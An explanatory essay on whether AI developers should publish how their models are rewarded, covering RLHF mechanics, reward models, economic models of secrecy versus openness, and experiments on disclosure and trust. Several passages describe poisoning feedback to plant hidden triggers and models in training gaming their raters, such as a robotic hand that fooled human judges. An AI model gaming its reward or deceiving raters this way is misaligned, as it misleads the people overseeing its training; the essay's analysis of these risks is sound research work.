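# Disclosing how AI systems are rewarded: the risk of gaming and the case for trust

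## How AI systems learn from feedback, and who could game it

Companies that build AI chatbots train them in two broad stages. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. The developer then adjusts the model using feedback on its answers. For example, a paid worker chooses between two replies, a user presses a thumbs-up button, or a program checks whether the answer to a sum is right. A feedback process is all the steps from such a judgment to a change in the model or in its place on a public ranking.

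Developers publish some parts of this process and keep others private. Publishing lets outsiders check what a model is rewarded for. It can also show someone how to get the reward without deserving it, and firms commonly give this reason for hiding scoring rules of all kinds. Whether it is a good reason depends on which part would become public and who would read it.

### One answer, from rater to update

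The best-documented method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer, based on past judgments. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual steps. The developer teaches a language model to answer questions, collects people's preferences between answers, fits a scoring model to those preferences, and uses the scores to adjust the language model.

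Suppose someone asks why the leaves of a tomato plant are turning yellow, and the model writes two answers. The cautious answer gives overwatering as a possible cause and includes a question about how often the plant is watered. The confident answer gives magnesium deficiency as the cause and recommends a product. A rater (anyone, paid or not, whose judgment is used to train the model) reads both and clicks the cautious one. That click, stored with the question and the two answers, is one item of preference data.

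The record of a comparison doesn't include the reason for the choice or how much better the winner was, and this can mislead. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A plain answer is always worth 1 to a rater. An ambitious answer is worth 10, but the rater notices its value only 40% of the time and otherwise scores it 0. Comparisons will favour the plain answer by 60 to 40, even though the ambitious one averages 4 on the rater's own scores.

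Nobody can ask a rater about every answer a chatbot might give, so the developer trains a reward model to stand in for the raters. This is usually a language model with its output altered, so that it returns a single number for a question and an answer. The standard link between those numbers and people's choices is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

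Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the reward model gives the cautious tomato answer 1.8 and the confident one 0.6, the difference is 1.2, e^−1.2 is about 0.30, and the probability is 1/1.30, or about 77%. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the probability. A score therefore means nothing by itself, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons, not a measuring device.

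Training adjusts the reward model to give higher probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice, which is about 0.26 here. If the rater had clicked on the magnesium answer, to which the reward model gave only 23%, the penalty would have been 1.46, and the push on the two scores would have been more than three times as strong. Labels that contradict the reward model therefore change it most, which is desirable when a rater has spotted something new but also makes false labels worth supplying.

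The chatbot itself changes only at this stage. It writes several answers to each question in a new batch, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm alters the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely. No person needs to read these answers. The tomato rater's click affects the chatbot only through the reward model, and may change how it talks about mortgages. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Casper and colleagues report that without one, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

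Paid comparisons are one of several sources of reward. A chat product can log its users' clicks and thumbs-up presses at almost no cost. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) shows visitors anonymous answers from competing models and turns their votes into a ranking, which matters to developers whether or not anyone trains on the votes. Automated graders score output without human involvement. Some run a program's tests or compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, while others are language models instructed to judge. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing power that goes into leading models, and much of it now uses checkable answers.

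### What a developer could disclose

"Publishing the feedback process" could mean at least seven different things. They appear here roughly from least to most useful to a manipulator.

1. The intended behaviour: a statement of what the developer wants from the model, such as honesty, or refusal to help build weapons. A manipulator could guess most of it.
2. Who the raters are, and how the developer picks them. OpenAI, for instance, has reported that roughly half of one group of raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. Outsiders learn whose taste the model has absorbed; a manipulator learns, at most, whom to approach.
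3. The raters' instructions: which features of an answer count, and which of them wins in a conflict. A manipulator can aim at those features.
4. The aggregation rule, which turns many judgments into one score. It decides a good deal, because raters differ: in three projects that Casper and colleagues cite, rates of agreement ran from 63% to 77%. The usual method treats the disagreement as noise, and the majority wins. Someone who knows how votes combine can estimate how many false ones they need.
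5. The raw preference data. Anyone with enough of it can fit their own reward model by the formula above and practise on that.
6. The reward model itself, which removes the guesswork. Its owner can score a thousand drafts in private and submit the best. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, complained that developers had historically neither released these models openly nor evaluated them rigorously, although this is the point at which values enter the system.
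7. The live checks against abuse: questions with known answers hidden among the real ones, the voting patterns that get an account banned. Like roadside breath tests, many of these work best on people who do not know where they are.

The top of this order follows a principle from *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg's study of algorithms that judge people, such as those that inform parole decisions. A prisoner can't change the result just by learning that the algorithm predicts rearrest as a stand-in for violent crime. To game it, he needs to know which facts about him go in and something about how the algorithm combines them. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that decision makers should generally disclose the quantity they are predicting, because people can rarely exploit that disclosure and it is very useful for holding decision makers to account.

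Further down the list, the order depends on who is using the information. A company tuning a model for a leaderboard would probably gain more from the raw votes than from the spam filter, while a spammer would probably gain more from the filter. How much disclosing an item endangers the process also doesn't indicate how much it would benefit the public. Casper and colleagues want developers who gather examples from a public application to describe their defences against false data, which belong to the last item, though they would accept disclosure to auditors.

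### Who could exploit it

Raters have the most direct access. Developers often pay them by the item, which encourages them to rush, and some knowledge workers now pass their tasks to a chatbot. A hostile rater could do more harm by preferring harmful answers whenever a particular phrase appears, which could plant a hidden trigger in the model. This is an example of poisoning, which means supplying false or slanted feedback to change what a model learns. In 2023, Casper and colleagues thought it was unclear how feasible such an attack on RLHF was, but they pointed to a similar attack on instruction training that had succeeded with very few examples.

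Ordinary users have the same power, though each has less of it, wherever a developer trains on their clicks. Most have no motive to abuse it, though an organised group might. Companies on a public ranking do have a motive, because a high place brings customers. They can tailor answers to voters' tastes or, more crudely, arrange votes. Outside attackers may want to weaken a model's refusals or insert a message they favour, but they must first get into the process through fake or stolen accounts. They can also do more with a model that has been published. According to Casper and colleagues, access to inputs and outputs is enough for many attacks, and having the weights, the numbers that make up the model, enables stronger ones.

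The last candidate is the model in training, which can game its feedback without a motive or a leaked document. Through trial and error, it will find whatever the raters or the reward model score too highly. In one experiment, people who saw only flat images rated a robotic hand's attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it. Raters can misjudge text too. In another experiment, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed over half of the critical errors. Keeping the rules from the public doesn't prevent this kind of gaming, because the model receives scores repeatedly during training.

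### Gaming and improvement

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced gaming as a formal problem for machine learning, using the example of a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. The number of books in the parents' home is a good predictor until parents hear of it and fill the attic with books that nobody reads. This raises the child's score without making the child any better prepared.

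People can respond to a published rule by improving as well as by gaming it. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish the two by their effects on the prediction and on the true quality it estimates. Gaming changes only the prediction, while improvement raises both. They judge a whole rule by how much the average true quality changes after people respond to it. If the average rises, the rule encourages improvement.

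Their running example is an employer whose filter counts contributions to open-source software. If writing such code makes people better engineers, applicants who write more of it to pass the filter become worth hiring. If good engineers merely tend to write more of it, the extra contributions can get applicants through the filter without making them better engineers. The published rule is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it alone whether it will lead to improvement or gaming. Miller and colleagues prove the stronger result that designing rules to reward improvement is as hard as discovering what causes what.

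RLHF presents the same choice. Suppose a developer tells raters to favour answers with sources and publishes those instructions. A rival could train its model to find and check sources, or to add plausible references without checking them. A hurried rater would favour either kind of answer.

Gaming also needs a wider definition for feedback processes than for school admissions, because raters and voters help to write the rule, while parents face one that someone else has fixed. Gaming here means behaviour that raises a score, or changes what earns reward, without the improvement that the score should measure. Calling behaviour gaming is a judgment, usually the operator's. Cofone and Strandburg count gaming as beneficial when a deserving person uses knowledge of an algorithm to correct its mistake about her.

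Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Any score captures only part of what its designers care about, so pressure to raise the score leads to whatever changes raise it most easily. In RLHF, the measure is people's approval, which stands in for what would benefit them, and training applies strong pressure to raise approval.

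### Two claims about secrecy

The case for secrecy is that people who cannot see a rule cannot tailor their behavior to it, so the signal stays informative. Credit bureaus make this argument. According to Cofone and Strandburg, the United States tax authority withholds both the formula that helps it choose returns to audit and the scores the formula produces. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good performance, but they call it "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from results.

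The opposing argument is that secrecy protects whoever keeps it. A decision maker who fears gaming can hide its rule or build one that is harder to game. Cofone and Strandburg point out that hiding the rule may serve the decision maker's interests even where a better rule would serve the public more. A developer with careless raters, or with a reward model that favours answers just for being long, has as much reason to cite gaming as a developer with a sound process under real attack, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart. OpenAI disclosed that it once selected raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers, so critics can ask how that affected the opinions its model expresses.

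Cofone and Strandburg go further and argue that people can game algorithms in only a narrow range of situations. Two of their reasons apply poorly to AI training. They point out that the people an algorithm judges seldom record the data about themselves, but raters and voters do. They also point out that a complex algorithm is hard to game because one would have to change many features together. Most loan applicants can't do that, but a training algorithm does it routinely. Their other main point, that disclosure can be partial, still holds. The two claims can both be true, of different items on the list, and a developer has a much weaker case for citing gaming to withhold its raters' demographics than to withhold its live checks.

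Formal models of whether to disclose a rule support secrecy less than its popularity would suggest. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) finds that openness benefits the firm itself under a broad set of conditions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines situations in which users who cannot see a rule try to learn it, then try to game it based on their best guess.

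## When hiding a scoring rule helps, and when it backfires

In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service should not know which parts of the syllabus the examiners would ask about, so that they would have to learn all of it. Published criteria have also led to abuses. *U.S. News* printed the weights behind its ranking of American law schools, and schools responded by cutting their full-time intake to raise median test scores and by inventing jobs for their own graduates.

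Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyze when an employer gains by leaving a worker unsure how his pay will depend on his work. In their model, secrecy helps under fairly specific conditions. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, which models a firm hiring staff, gives nearly the opposite advice. The two models make different assumptions about what the person being scored knows and can do, so neither result can be applied to a feedback process without checking whether its assumptions hold there.

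### A worker with two tasks

An employer needs software both written and documented, and neither is much use to her without the other. Her worker finds one of these tasks slightly more pleasant, but she doesn't know which. Suppose he has ten hours, and spends *a* hours on one task and *b* on the other. (The numbers are an illustration, not taken from the paper.) If she announces that pay will be 0.5a + 0.5b, he earns 5 however he splits his time. He then has no financial reason to work on the task he likes less, so he spends all ten hours on the one he prefers, even if he prefers it only very slightly.

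Now suppose she announces that a coin toss will decide between two formulas, 0.8a + 0.2b and 0.2a + 0.8b, and that he will learn the result only when he has finished. An even split still earns 5 for certain. Ten hours on one task earns either 8 or 2, which also averages 5, but this worker dislikes risk. Risk aversion is commonly represented by valuing pay at its square root, so that each extra pound matters less than the one before. The even split is then worth √5, or 2.24, while the gamble is worth the average of √8 and √2, or 2.12. He now has a reason to do some of both. He may still tilt slightly toward a task he prefers, since a six-to-four split lowers the value by only about 0.004.

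A worker who is indifferent to risk cares only about the average, which is 5 for every split, so the coin toss doesn't stop him from spending ten hours on his favourite task.

Ederer and colleagues prove that, as long as pay is a simple weighted sum, the employer cannot avoid the coin by offering a choice of contracts that each pay extra for one of the tasks. No menu of published contracts can get both workers who like documentation and workers who dislike it to do some of each task. A worker who dislikes documentation won't write any unless his contract pays more for it. But a worker who likes documentation would choose that contract too, and would then write only documentation.

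In the full model the worker also decides how hard to work, and the employer sees only noisy measures of what he did. The result is simplest when the task that loses the toss earns nothing at all. If the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the difference between his two efforts is then:

gap = ln(λ) / (r × β)

Here λ is how many times more burdensome he finds the disliked task than the other one, r is his aversion to risk, and β is the rate of pay on the task the toss selects. With λ = 1.1, β = 1 and r = 4, he divides his effort almost evenly, putting about 0.24 into the task he prefers and 0.22 into the one he dislikes. If r is 0.5 instead, those efforts are 0.33 and 0.14. Once r falls to about 0.2, he stops doing the disliked task, as he would under a published formula.

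In this model, the worker knows both formulas and that each has a 50% chance of applying, but not which one the toss selected. This is much closer to an exam with a published syllabus than to an unexplained credit score, so the model gives little support to a firm that wants to hide its criteria altogether.

### What the uncertainty costs

Uncertain pay is unpleasant for someone who dislikes risk, and the employer has to pay more to keep a worker who bears it. If a published contract would produce equally useful work, it is therefore the cheaper option. Ederer and colleagues show that one always exists in any of three circumstances:

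- The worker has no private information. If the employer knows which task he dislikes, she can pay more for that one. If he dislikes neither, equal weights are enough.
- The worker is not averse enough to risk, so he neglects one task even when he is unsure of the weights. The employer then pays for the uncertainty and gets nothing for it.
- The employer has little need for balance. If a worker finds documentation 50% more costly than coding, and the employer values the neglected task only 20% more than the other, he should specialise.

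The first result slightly favors openness because it assumes that a worker who is indifferent between two ways of dividing his time will choose the one his employer prefers. The ten-hour example shows how easily that assumption can fail.

Secrecy is better when all three ingredients are present and at least one of several further conditions holds. The worker's preference may be real but slight, so that a little uncertainty is enough to even out his effort. He may be very averse to risk while the employer's measurements are precise. Or the errors in the two measurements may be small, or may rise and fall together. This last condition matters because lopsided weights cancel out less of the error than equal weights do. The proofs cover extreme versions of each condition, where the employer does almost as well as if she knew the worker's preference. Numerical comparisons suggest that secrecy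 is also better in less extreme cases.

The result of the comparison depends heavily on excluding more complicated published contracts. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that if the employer could publish any formula she liked, some formula would match the incentives of the coin toss at lower cost. In the ten-hour example, the gamble on 8 or 2 is worth as much to the worker as a certain payment of 4.50. The employer could announce that an even split pays 5 and that ten hours on one task pays 4.50. The worker would face the same choice as before, without the risk, and the employer would pay less on average for lopsided work. Ederer and colleagues respond that such formulas are hard to describe and understand. They cite an experiment by Abeler and Jäger in which people facing complex payment schemes chose effort levels further from the most profitable one. That response is reasonable for hospital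 managers or sales staff, but weaker when the party being scored is a company with its own statisticians.

### Publishing a signal that people will copy

In the two-task model, both tasks are useful, and gaming means neglecting one of them. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* studies a scoring rule that rewards something with no value of its own. In its model, a firm wants to hire productive people and can observe causal features, which make a person more productive, and correlational features, which only tend to accompany ability. Firms fear that a correlational feature, like the books in the school admissions example, will stop predicting anything once they publish it.

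The paper accepts that this can happen but argues that the firm may still be better off publishing its rule. Once the correlational feature no longer separates applicants, able people need another way to stand out. If the causal feature is easier for them to acquire than for others, they acquire it. The firm can then identify them more easily, and they are better at the job. In some cases the algorithm even predicts more accurately after publication. The firm can benefit even when most of the hidden rule's accuracy came from correlational features that applicants could fake with almost no effort.

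In an invented example, a job is worth 10 to each of 200 applicants, half of them able. The firm has a secret rule of hiring people with a particular hobby, which 90 of the able applicants and 10 of the others happen to have. A training course would make anyone more productive, but the applicants know the firm ignores it, so nobody enrols. The firm hires 100 people, of whom 90 are able and none has taken the course.

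Then the firm publishes its rule, and all 200 applicants take up the hobby. The firm starts hiring applicants who have taken the course instead. The course takes 4 units of time and effort for an able applicant and 12 for the others, so all the able applicants take it and none of the others do. The firm still hires 100 people, and now all of them are able and trained.

The applicants who had jobs under the secret rule are worse off. The 90 able people with the hobby used to get 10 for nothing and now keep 6 after paying for the course. The 10 less able people with the hobby lose their jobs. Only the 10 able people without the hobby gain, going from 0 to 6. The total for all applicants falls from 1,000 to 600. This fits the paper's finding that openness does not always make applicants better off, and it complicates the usual picture that companies want secrecy and the people they judge want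 disclosure.

The firm is not guaranteed to gain either. If the course cost able applicants 11, nobody would take it, and after publication everyone would have the hobby, so the firm would have no way to choose between applicants. If the course added little to productivity, most of the money spent on it would serve only to show who was able. Yan Huang, who co-wrote the paper, said in a summary by Carnegie Mellon University that the results extend beyond hiring to other settings where a firm wants to learn about people's private characteristics. According to the summary, the study left out other reasons for secrecy, including privacy and competition.

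The same reasoning can apply to AI models, though this example is an illustration and not a finding of the paper. A leaderboard's automated grader might give 10 points for a correct answer and 1 point for every 100 words, up to 500 words. Length might be a useful clue to correctness at first, if developers who check their facts also tend to write more. Correctness is the causal feature and length is the correlational one. Once the operator publishes the rule, every developer makes its model write 500 words and collects the same 5 points. Length no longer separates the models, so a developer can move up only by getting more answers right.

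The 500-word limit is essential because, without it, a wrong answer could make up for its mistake with another 1,000 words, and the developers would compete on length indefinitely. Even with the limit, readers get 500 words in reply to a question that needed ten. The operator could fix this by no longer awarding points for length. If accuracy were very expensive to improve, publishing the rule would only make answers longer.

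### The price of transparency and the price of opacity

Two groups of researchers have tried to put a number on the choice, and they made nearly opposite comparisons.

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, consider a professor who writes a reference for her own student. She wants the hiring committee to think the student somewhat better than he is. The committee knows, in a statistical sense, how much professors exaggerate, and allows for it when it sorts candidates into grades. The price of transparency is a ratio:

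price of transparency = error when the professor acts strategically / error when she reports truthfully

The error is the average squared difference between a candidate's true quality and the value the committee assigns to his grade. The top line is for an open system, in which the professor knows how the committee will use her letter, and the bottom line is for a secret one.

Suppose the inflation that professors would like has twice the variance of true quality and is unrelated to it. The professor's best policy is then to add half of the inflation she would like, because the committee will discount a letter that carries too much noise. The committee responds by shrinking each letter's claim by a third towards the average. The formulas then give a price of transparency of about 3.5 if the committee sorts candidates into four grades, and about 1.6 if it uses only two. Much of the difference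 arises because truthful letters allow very accurate sorting into four grades, which makes the ratio's denominator small.

The ratio can never fall below 1, because its definition assumes that every letter is truthful when the rule is secret, and a truthful letter is the most informative one a committee could receive. But professors have long exaggerated in references without knowing any committee's formula. The ratio is a useful measure of the damage strategic reporting does compared with honesty, but it doesn't show that secrecy would produce honesty. A firm that cited it as evidence for secrecy would be assuming what it was trying to prove.

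*Strategic Classification in the Dark* drops that assumption. Its example is a bank that has already built a rule meant to withstand gaming and must decide whether to publish it. If the bank keeps the rule secret, applicants look at which of their acquaintances got loans, guess the rule and adjust their applications to fit the guess. The price of opacity is a difference:

price of opacity = error when applicants respond to their guess − error when they respond to the actual rule

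Keeping the scoring rule secret can make the bank less accurate. It can also make the bank more accurate, when people who should not have loans happen to guess the rule wrong and are turned down as a result.

Even good guesses may not make the two errors almost equal, and a simplified case from the paper shows why. Applicants' true scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the bank wants to lend to everyone above 0. Each applicant can raise their score at a cost of 1 per point, and a loan is worth 2 to them, so they will raise their score by up to 2 points if that gets them the loan. A bank that expects this sets the cutoff at 2. If it publishes the cutoff, only applicants who started at 0 or above will reach it, so the bank makes no mistakes.

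Suppose instead that the bank hides the cutoff and applicants guess 1.99. Creditworthy people with scores between 0 and 1.99, about 48% of all applicants, raise their scores only to 1.99, and the bank refuses them. The bank had raised its cutoff because it expected these people to reach it. A guess of 2.01 would have done almost no harm, because nearly everyone who deserved a loan would have qualified. In the paper's simulation of this case, the price of opacity began at about 0.5, or 50 percentage points of error, when each applicant had seen only a few past decisions. It levelled off at around 0.3 after about 100 decisions, although the guesses were by then very accurate.

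Some applicants get a different decision under the secret rule because they acted on a guess about it. The paper proves that all of them are refused loans they would have got under the open rule. Some of those refusals correct mistakes the open rule would have made, but there can't be more corrections than there were mistakes. So if the open rule is wrong about 10% of applicants and the affected group is 30% of applicants, at most 10 points of the refusals are corrections and at least 20 are new errors. Secrecy then raises the error rate by at least 10 points, an increase called the "price of opacity". In general, secrecy must make the bank less accurate whenever the affected group's share of applicants is more than twice the open rule's error rate.

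The researchers also ran the comparison on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. When the simulated applicants knew the rule, the gaming-resistant method was about as accurate as a simple method was on unaltered applications (84%). When the applicants had to guess the rule from a handful of examples, its error rate was about 9 percentage points higher. With 4,096 examples each, it was still about 4 points higher.

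Hiding the rule especially hurt people with little information. When applicants had few examples to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy ones whom the open rule would have approved were refused. Prosper's records include a social network, so the researchers could also simulate what each person would have learned from friends and friends of friends. One applicant would have got a loan by applying honestly. But all except one of her contacts had been refused, so she badly misjudged the rule, and the changes she made to satisfy it led to her refusal.

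The loan applications are real, but the gaming is simulated, and the simulated applicants in the main experiments aim for the guessed cutoff with no margin for error. Real people who badly wanted a loan would probably aim higher. The comparison also holds the rule fixed, and that rule sets a high bar because the bank expects well-informed gaming. A bank that hid a more lenient rule in a market where gaming was rare might do better than it does in these experiments. The results are strongest as evidence against toughening a rule to counter gaming and then hiding it as an extra precaution.

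### Leaks, revisions and repeated attempts

The case for secrecy assumes that the secret will last. Hardt and colleagues warn that scoring rules leak. In Germany, for example, volunteers donated their own records to a project that set out to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's credit score. A formula that stays in use for years gives people time for such projects. A coin toss is much easier to protect, because the employer can toss the coin after the worker has finished, so there is nothing to leak beforehand. If she tosses early and he hears the result, he spends all ten hours on the better-paid task, and she pays him 8 for work as lopsided as she would have got for 5 under the published formula.

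The worker also has to believe that the employer will keep to the arrangement, though Ederer and colleagues find that this matters less than one might expect. If she picks the odds at the same time as he chooses his effort, the outcome is the same. If she picks the formula after seeing his work, he balances his effort even more, because she is likely to pay less for the task he favoured. In the ten-hour example, she would always pay 2 for lopsided work and 5 for an even split, so even a worker who didn't mind risk would split his hours evenly. But she could then drop the secrecy and publish the rule as "the lower of the two totals".

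Openness works only if the operator can change the rule after people respond to it. The hiring firm gained because it switched from hiring by the hobby to hiring by the course. If it had published the hobby as its criterion and kept using it, it would have hired at random. A leaderboard's operator can change the weights from one month to the next. A developer partway through an expensive training run may find it harder to replace a reward model that outsiders have learned to exploit, so it has a better reason for temporary secrecy than for permanent secrecy.

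Repeated attempts weaken secrecy most. Someone who knows only that a cutoff lies between 0 and 4 can locate it to within 0.004 in ten attempts by halving the range each time, provided they see whether each attempt passes. They can then submit the lowest score that passed, which also avoids the near misses that caused most of the trouble in the bank example. Secrecy then restrains only people who get a single chance, so an established company with many accounts has a large advantage over a first-time borrower.

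Changing the secret each time keeps the worker from learning it, but also gives him less reason to worry about the risk. If one coin toss sets his pay formula for a year, he can work out the result from a single payslip for a week in which he divided his time unevenly between the tasks. If the employer tosses again for every job, past payslips don't help him predict the next formula, but his luck averages out. Over 100 jobs of ten hours, all spent on his favourite task, he can expect a total of 500, give or take about 30. If he cares about the total and values it at its square root, the gamble lowers that value by less than 0.05%, compared with about 5% for a single toss. Someone who is cautious about one large bet can be almost indifferent to a long series of small ones. Random weights therefore suit an annual ranking or a final exam better than a stream of small rewards. A model in training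 receives a very long stream of them, and whether it behaves as if it disliked risk at all is a separate question.

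## Experiments on whether disclosure raises trust

People who want scoring rules published often argue that openness builds trust. A dispute over homework grades in a large university class suggests that this depends on how much people see. Some students noticed that their teaching assistant had marked more harshly than the others. They calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, but were upset again when the instructor released the original grades alongside the corrected ones. Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) reports an experiment based on this episode.

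### A grade with more or less explanation

The participants were taking a course on Coursera. Each had written an essay, which they and several classmates were to grade. An algorithm combined the classmates' grades, correcting for graders who were harsh, lenient or inaccurate. AI developers have a similar task when they combine many raters' judgments into one score. Kizilcec analysed 103 of the 120 students who took part, leaving out 17 who had not graded their own essay or had handed it in too late.

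Each student saw one of three versions of the results page, assigned at random. For 39 students, the page gave the grade in a single sentence and described it as the one their peers had awarded. Another 34 read that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for their peers' bias and accuracy, and read a short explanation of how it worked. The other 30 read the same explanation and also saw the grade each peer had given and how the procedure had adjusted it. All the students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. The measure of trust was the average of these four ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6.

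| What the student saw | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| An explanation of the procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| The explanation and the individual grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

A grade was "lower than expected" if the student's own grade for the essay was more than 2 points higher. The amount of explanation made no significant difference to trust across all the students, but it mattered for those who were disappointed. The explanation raised their trust to the level of everyone else's, and adding the individual grades removed the gain. Disappointed students who received both had an average trust of 2.77, slightly below that of disappointed students who had read only one sentence, but the difference is too small to show that full disclosure was worse than almost none.

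Kizilcec suggests two reasons. The extra numbers may have confused people, who reported understanding the system less well than those who read only the explanation. Or the numbers may have drawn attention back to the disappointing grade. The explanation also presented the algorithm as a correction for biased graders, so it was partly a reassurance, and a more neutral description might have raised trust less.

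The sample is small, with 103 students split into six groups averaging 17 each. If explanation made no difference, a pattern this strong would turn up by chance about 3.5% of the time. The experimenter also couldn't assign disappointment at random, and students who overrate their own essays may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Trust that a system deserves

The experiment doesn't show whether the grades were right. If the algorithm had treated the disappointed students unfairly, an explanation that restored their trust would have done them a disservice, because good disclosure should lower people's trust in a bad process. Trust is warranted when it rests on evidence that the system deserves it, but a questionnaire usually records only how much trust people feel.

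*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a way to measure whether explanations help people judge an AI system's answers or only make them more trusting. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, alongside any explanation the experimenters had assigned. Suppose people with no explanation accept two of the right answers and two of the wrong ones. An explanation that persuades them to accept all eight doubles their trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. If another explanation leads them to accept only the four right answers, they accept as many as before but make no mistakes. A survey of average trust would still favour the first explanation.

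A label can make people feel more trust in an AI product even when no evidence supports the label. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of smart fridges and voice assistants, most of them with a traffic-light label. Participants had learned that the label summed up how well a product met seven European Commission criteria for trustworthy AI. But the products did not exist, and a computer had paired them with labels at random. Trust and intention to use the product both rose steadily from red to green. Products without a label scored about the same as those with a yellow one.

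Participants understandably relied on the label, since they had little other information. But an unsupported green light raised their trust, so higher trust isn't evidence that a label is accurate. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (2023) proposes using labels to tell the public the outcome of an audit, and treats their value as dependent on the audit being genuine and credible.

Disclosure can lower trust for a good reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that exposes the manipulative tactics an AI agent is using. People who saw these disclosures rated their trust in the agent's good intentions at 3.51 on average, against 5.02 for people who did not, and the agent changed their beliefs less. This result would count as a failure if success meant higher trust. The damage also extended to other systems, since trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups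 after the researchers explained the study.

People may also lose trust over a fault that benefits them. In *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users* (2021), participants read about a fictional banking adviser whose users saw their balances grow twice as fast as other customers'. The researchers measured trust before and after giving participants further information about the adviser. Unequal effects on different groups reduced trust even among the people who benefited.

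### Telling people how a system was trained

Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, came closer to disclosing a feedback process. They showed 430 people a website that supposedly recognised emotions in photographs of faces, along with a sample of the labelled images used to train it. The labels were either all correct or half wrong, with happy faces marked sad and sad ones marked happy. Some participants then saw the system classify two new white faces and two new Black faces. It got either all four right or only the white faces right.

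Before seeing any results, people who thought the training data highly credible rated the system's competence and reliability at about 5.6 out of 7, while people who thought the data poor gave a rating of about 3.4. Among those who had seen the racially biased results, both groups gave a rating of about 3.6. Good labels therefore did not keep ratings of the system's competence high once people had seen it fail.

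Chen and Sundar estimate that accurate labels, by making the data seem more credible, still raised participants' willingness to act on the system's advice by at least 1.4 points on the seven-point scale, even after the biased results. They worry that this could encourage people to rely on a system despite obvious errors. The overall pattern was the same whether participants watched a crowd worker label images or labelled some themselves.

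Every participant saw some training data, so the experiment compares good labels with bad ones and can't show whether disclosure raises trust compared with disclosing nothing. The bad labels were also easy to spot, such as a smiling face labeled sad, but few users could tell whether a rater had chosen the better of two answers about tax law.

When the problem in the data is less obvious, most people seem to miss it. *Racial bias in AI training data* reports three experiments with 769 people and a similar emotion-reading system. Overall, showing participants whether the training images fairly represented different races did little to alert them to bias, and they judged the system by its performance instead. Black participants, however, perceived more bias when all the unhappy faces in the training data were Black.

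Information about the people who label the data may raise trust more, though perhaps too easily. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) finds that signs of racial diversity, either in the data or among the labellers, are associated with higher trust and an expectation that the system will be fair. The researchers attribute this to a mental shortcut in which people take a representative group as a sign of a fair system. A developer that hired a diverse group of raters but gave them poor instructions would still benefit from this shortcut.

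Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies of explainable AI and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. The correlation can't show whether the systems deserved that trust. Explaining one answer also differs from disclosing how a developer rewarded the model during training.

The best-known negative result, from Schilke and Reimann's *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), concerns people who admit to using AI in their work. A University of Arizona summary, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which people who were honest about using AI tended to lose trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), which varies how much newspaper readers learn about the use of AI in an article, finds that some disclosures avoid this dilemma, though readers'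 wish for more openness can still conflict with their trust. Both studies test disclosure of AI use rather than of how the AI was trained, so neither is much of an argument against publishing a feedback process.

### Choosing between good and bad systems

How people act on a disclosure is often more informative than how much trust they report. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, paid 330 people to make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake or whether to approve a loan. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

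Some people saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score from an outside test. The score was truthful but incomplete. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, which would perform poorly in practice because of their poor training data. Seeing the scores had no significant effect on how often people used an AI system, but it changed which systems they chose. With three bad systems in the pool, people who saw the scores got about 1.2 more decisions right in every ten. With six bad systems the gain was about 0.8, and with nine there was no significant gain.

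The benefit fades partly because high scores, even when honestly disclosed, are a poorer guide when more of the systems on the market are bad. When three systems are bad, eight have high scores and seven of those deserve them. When nine are bad, four have high scores and only one of those deserves its score.

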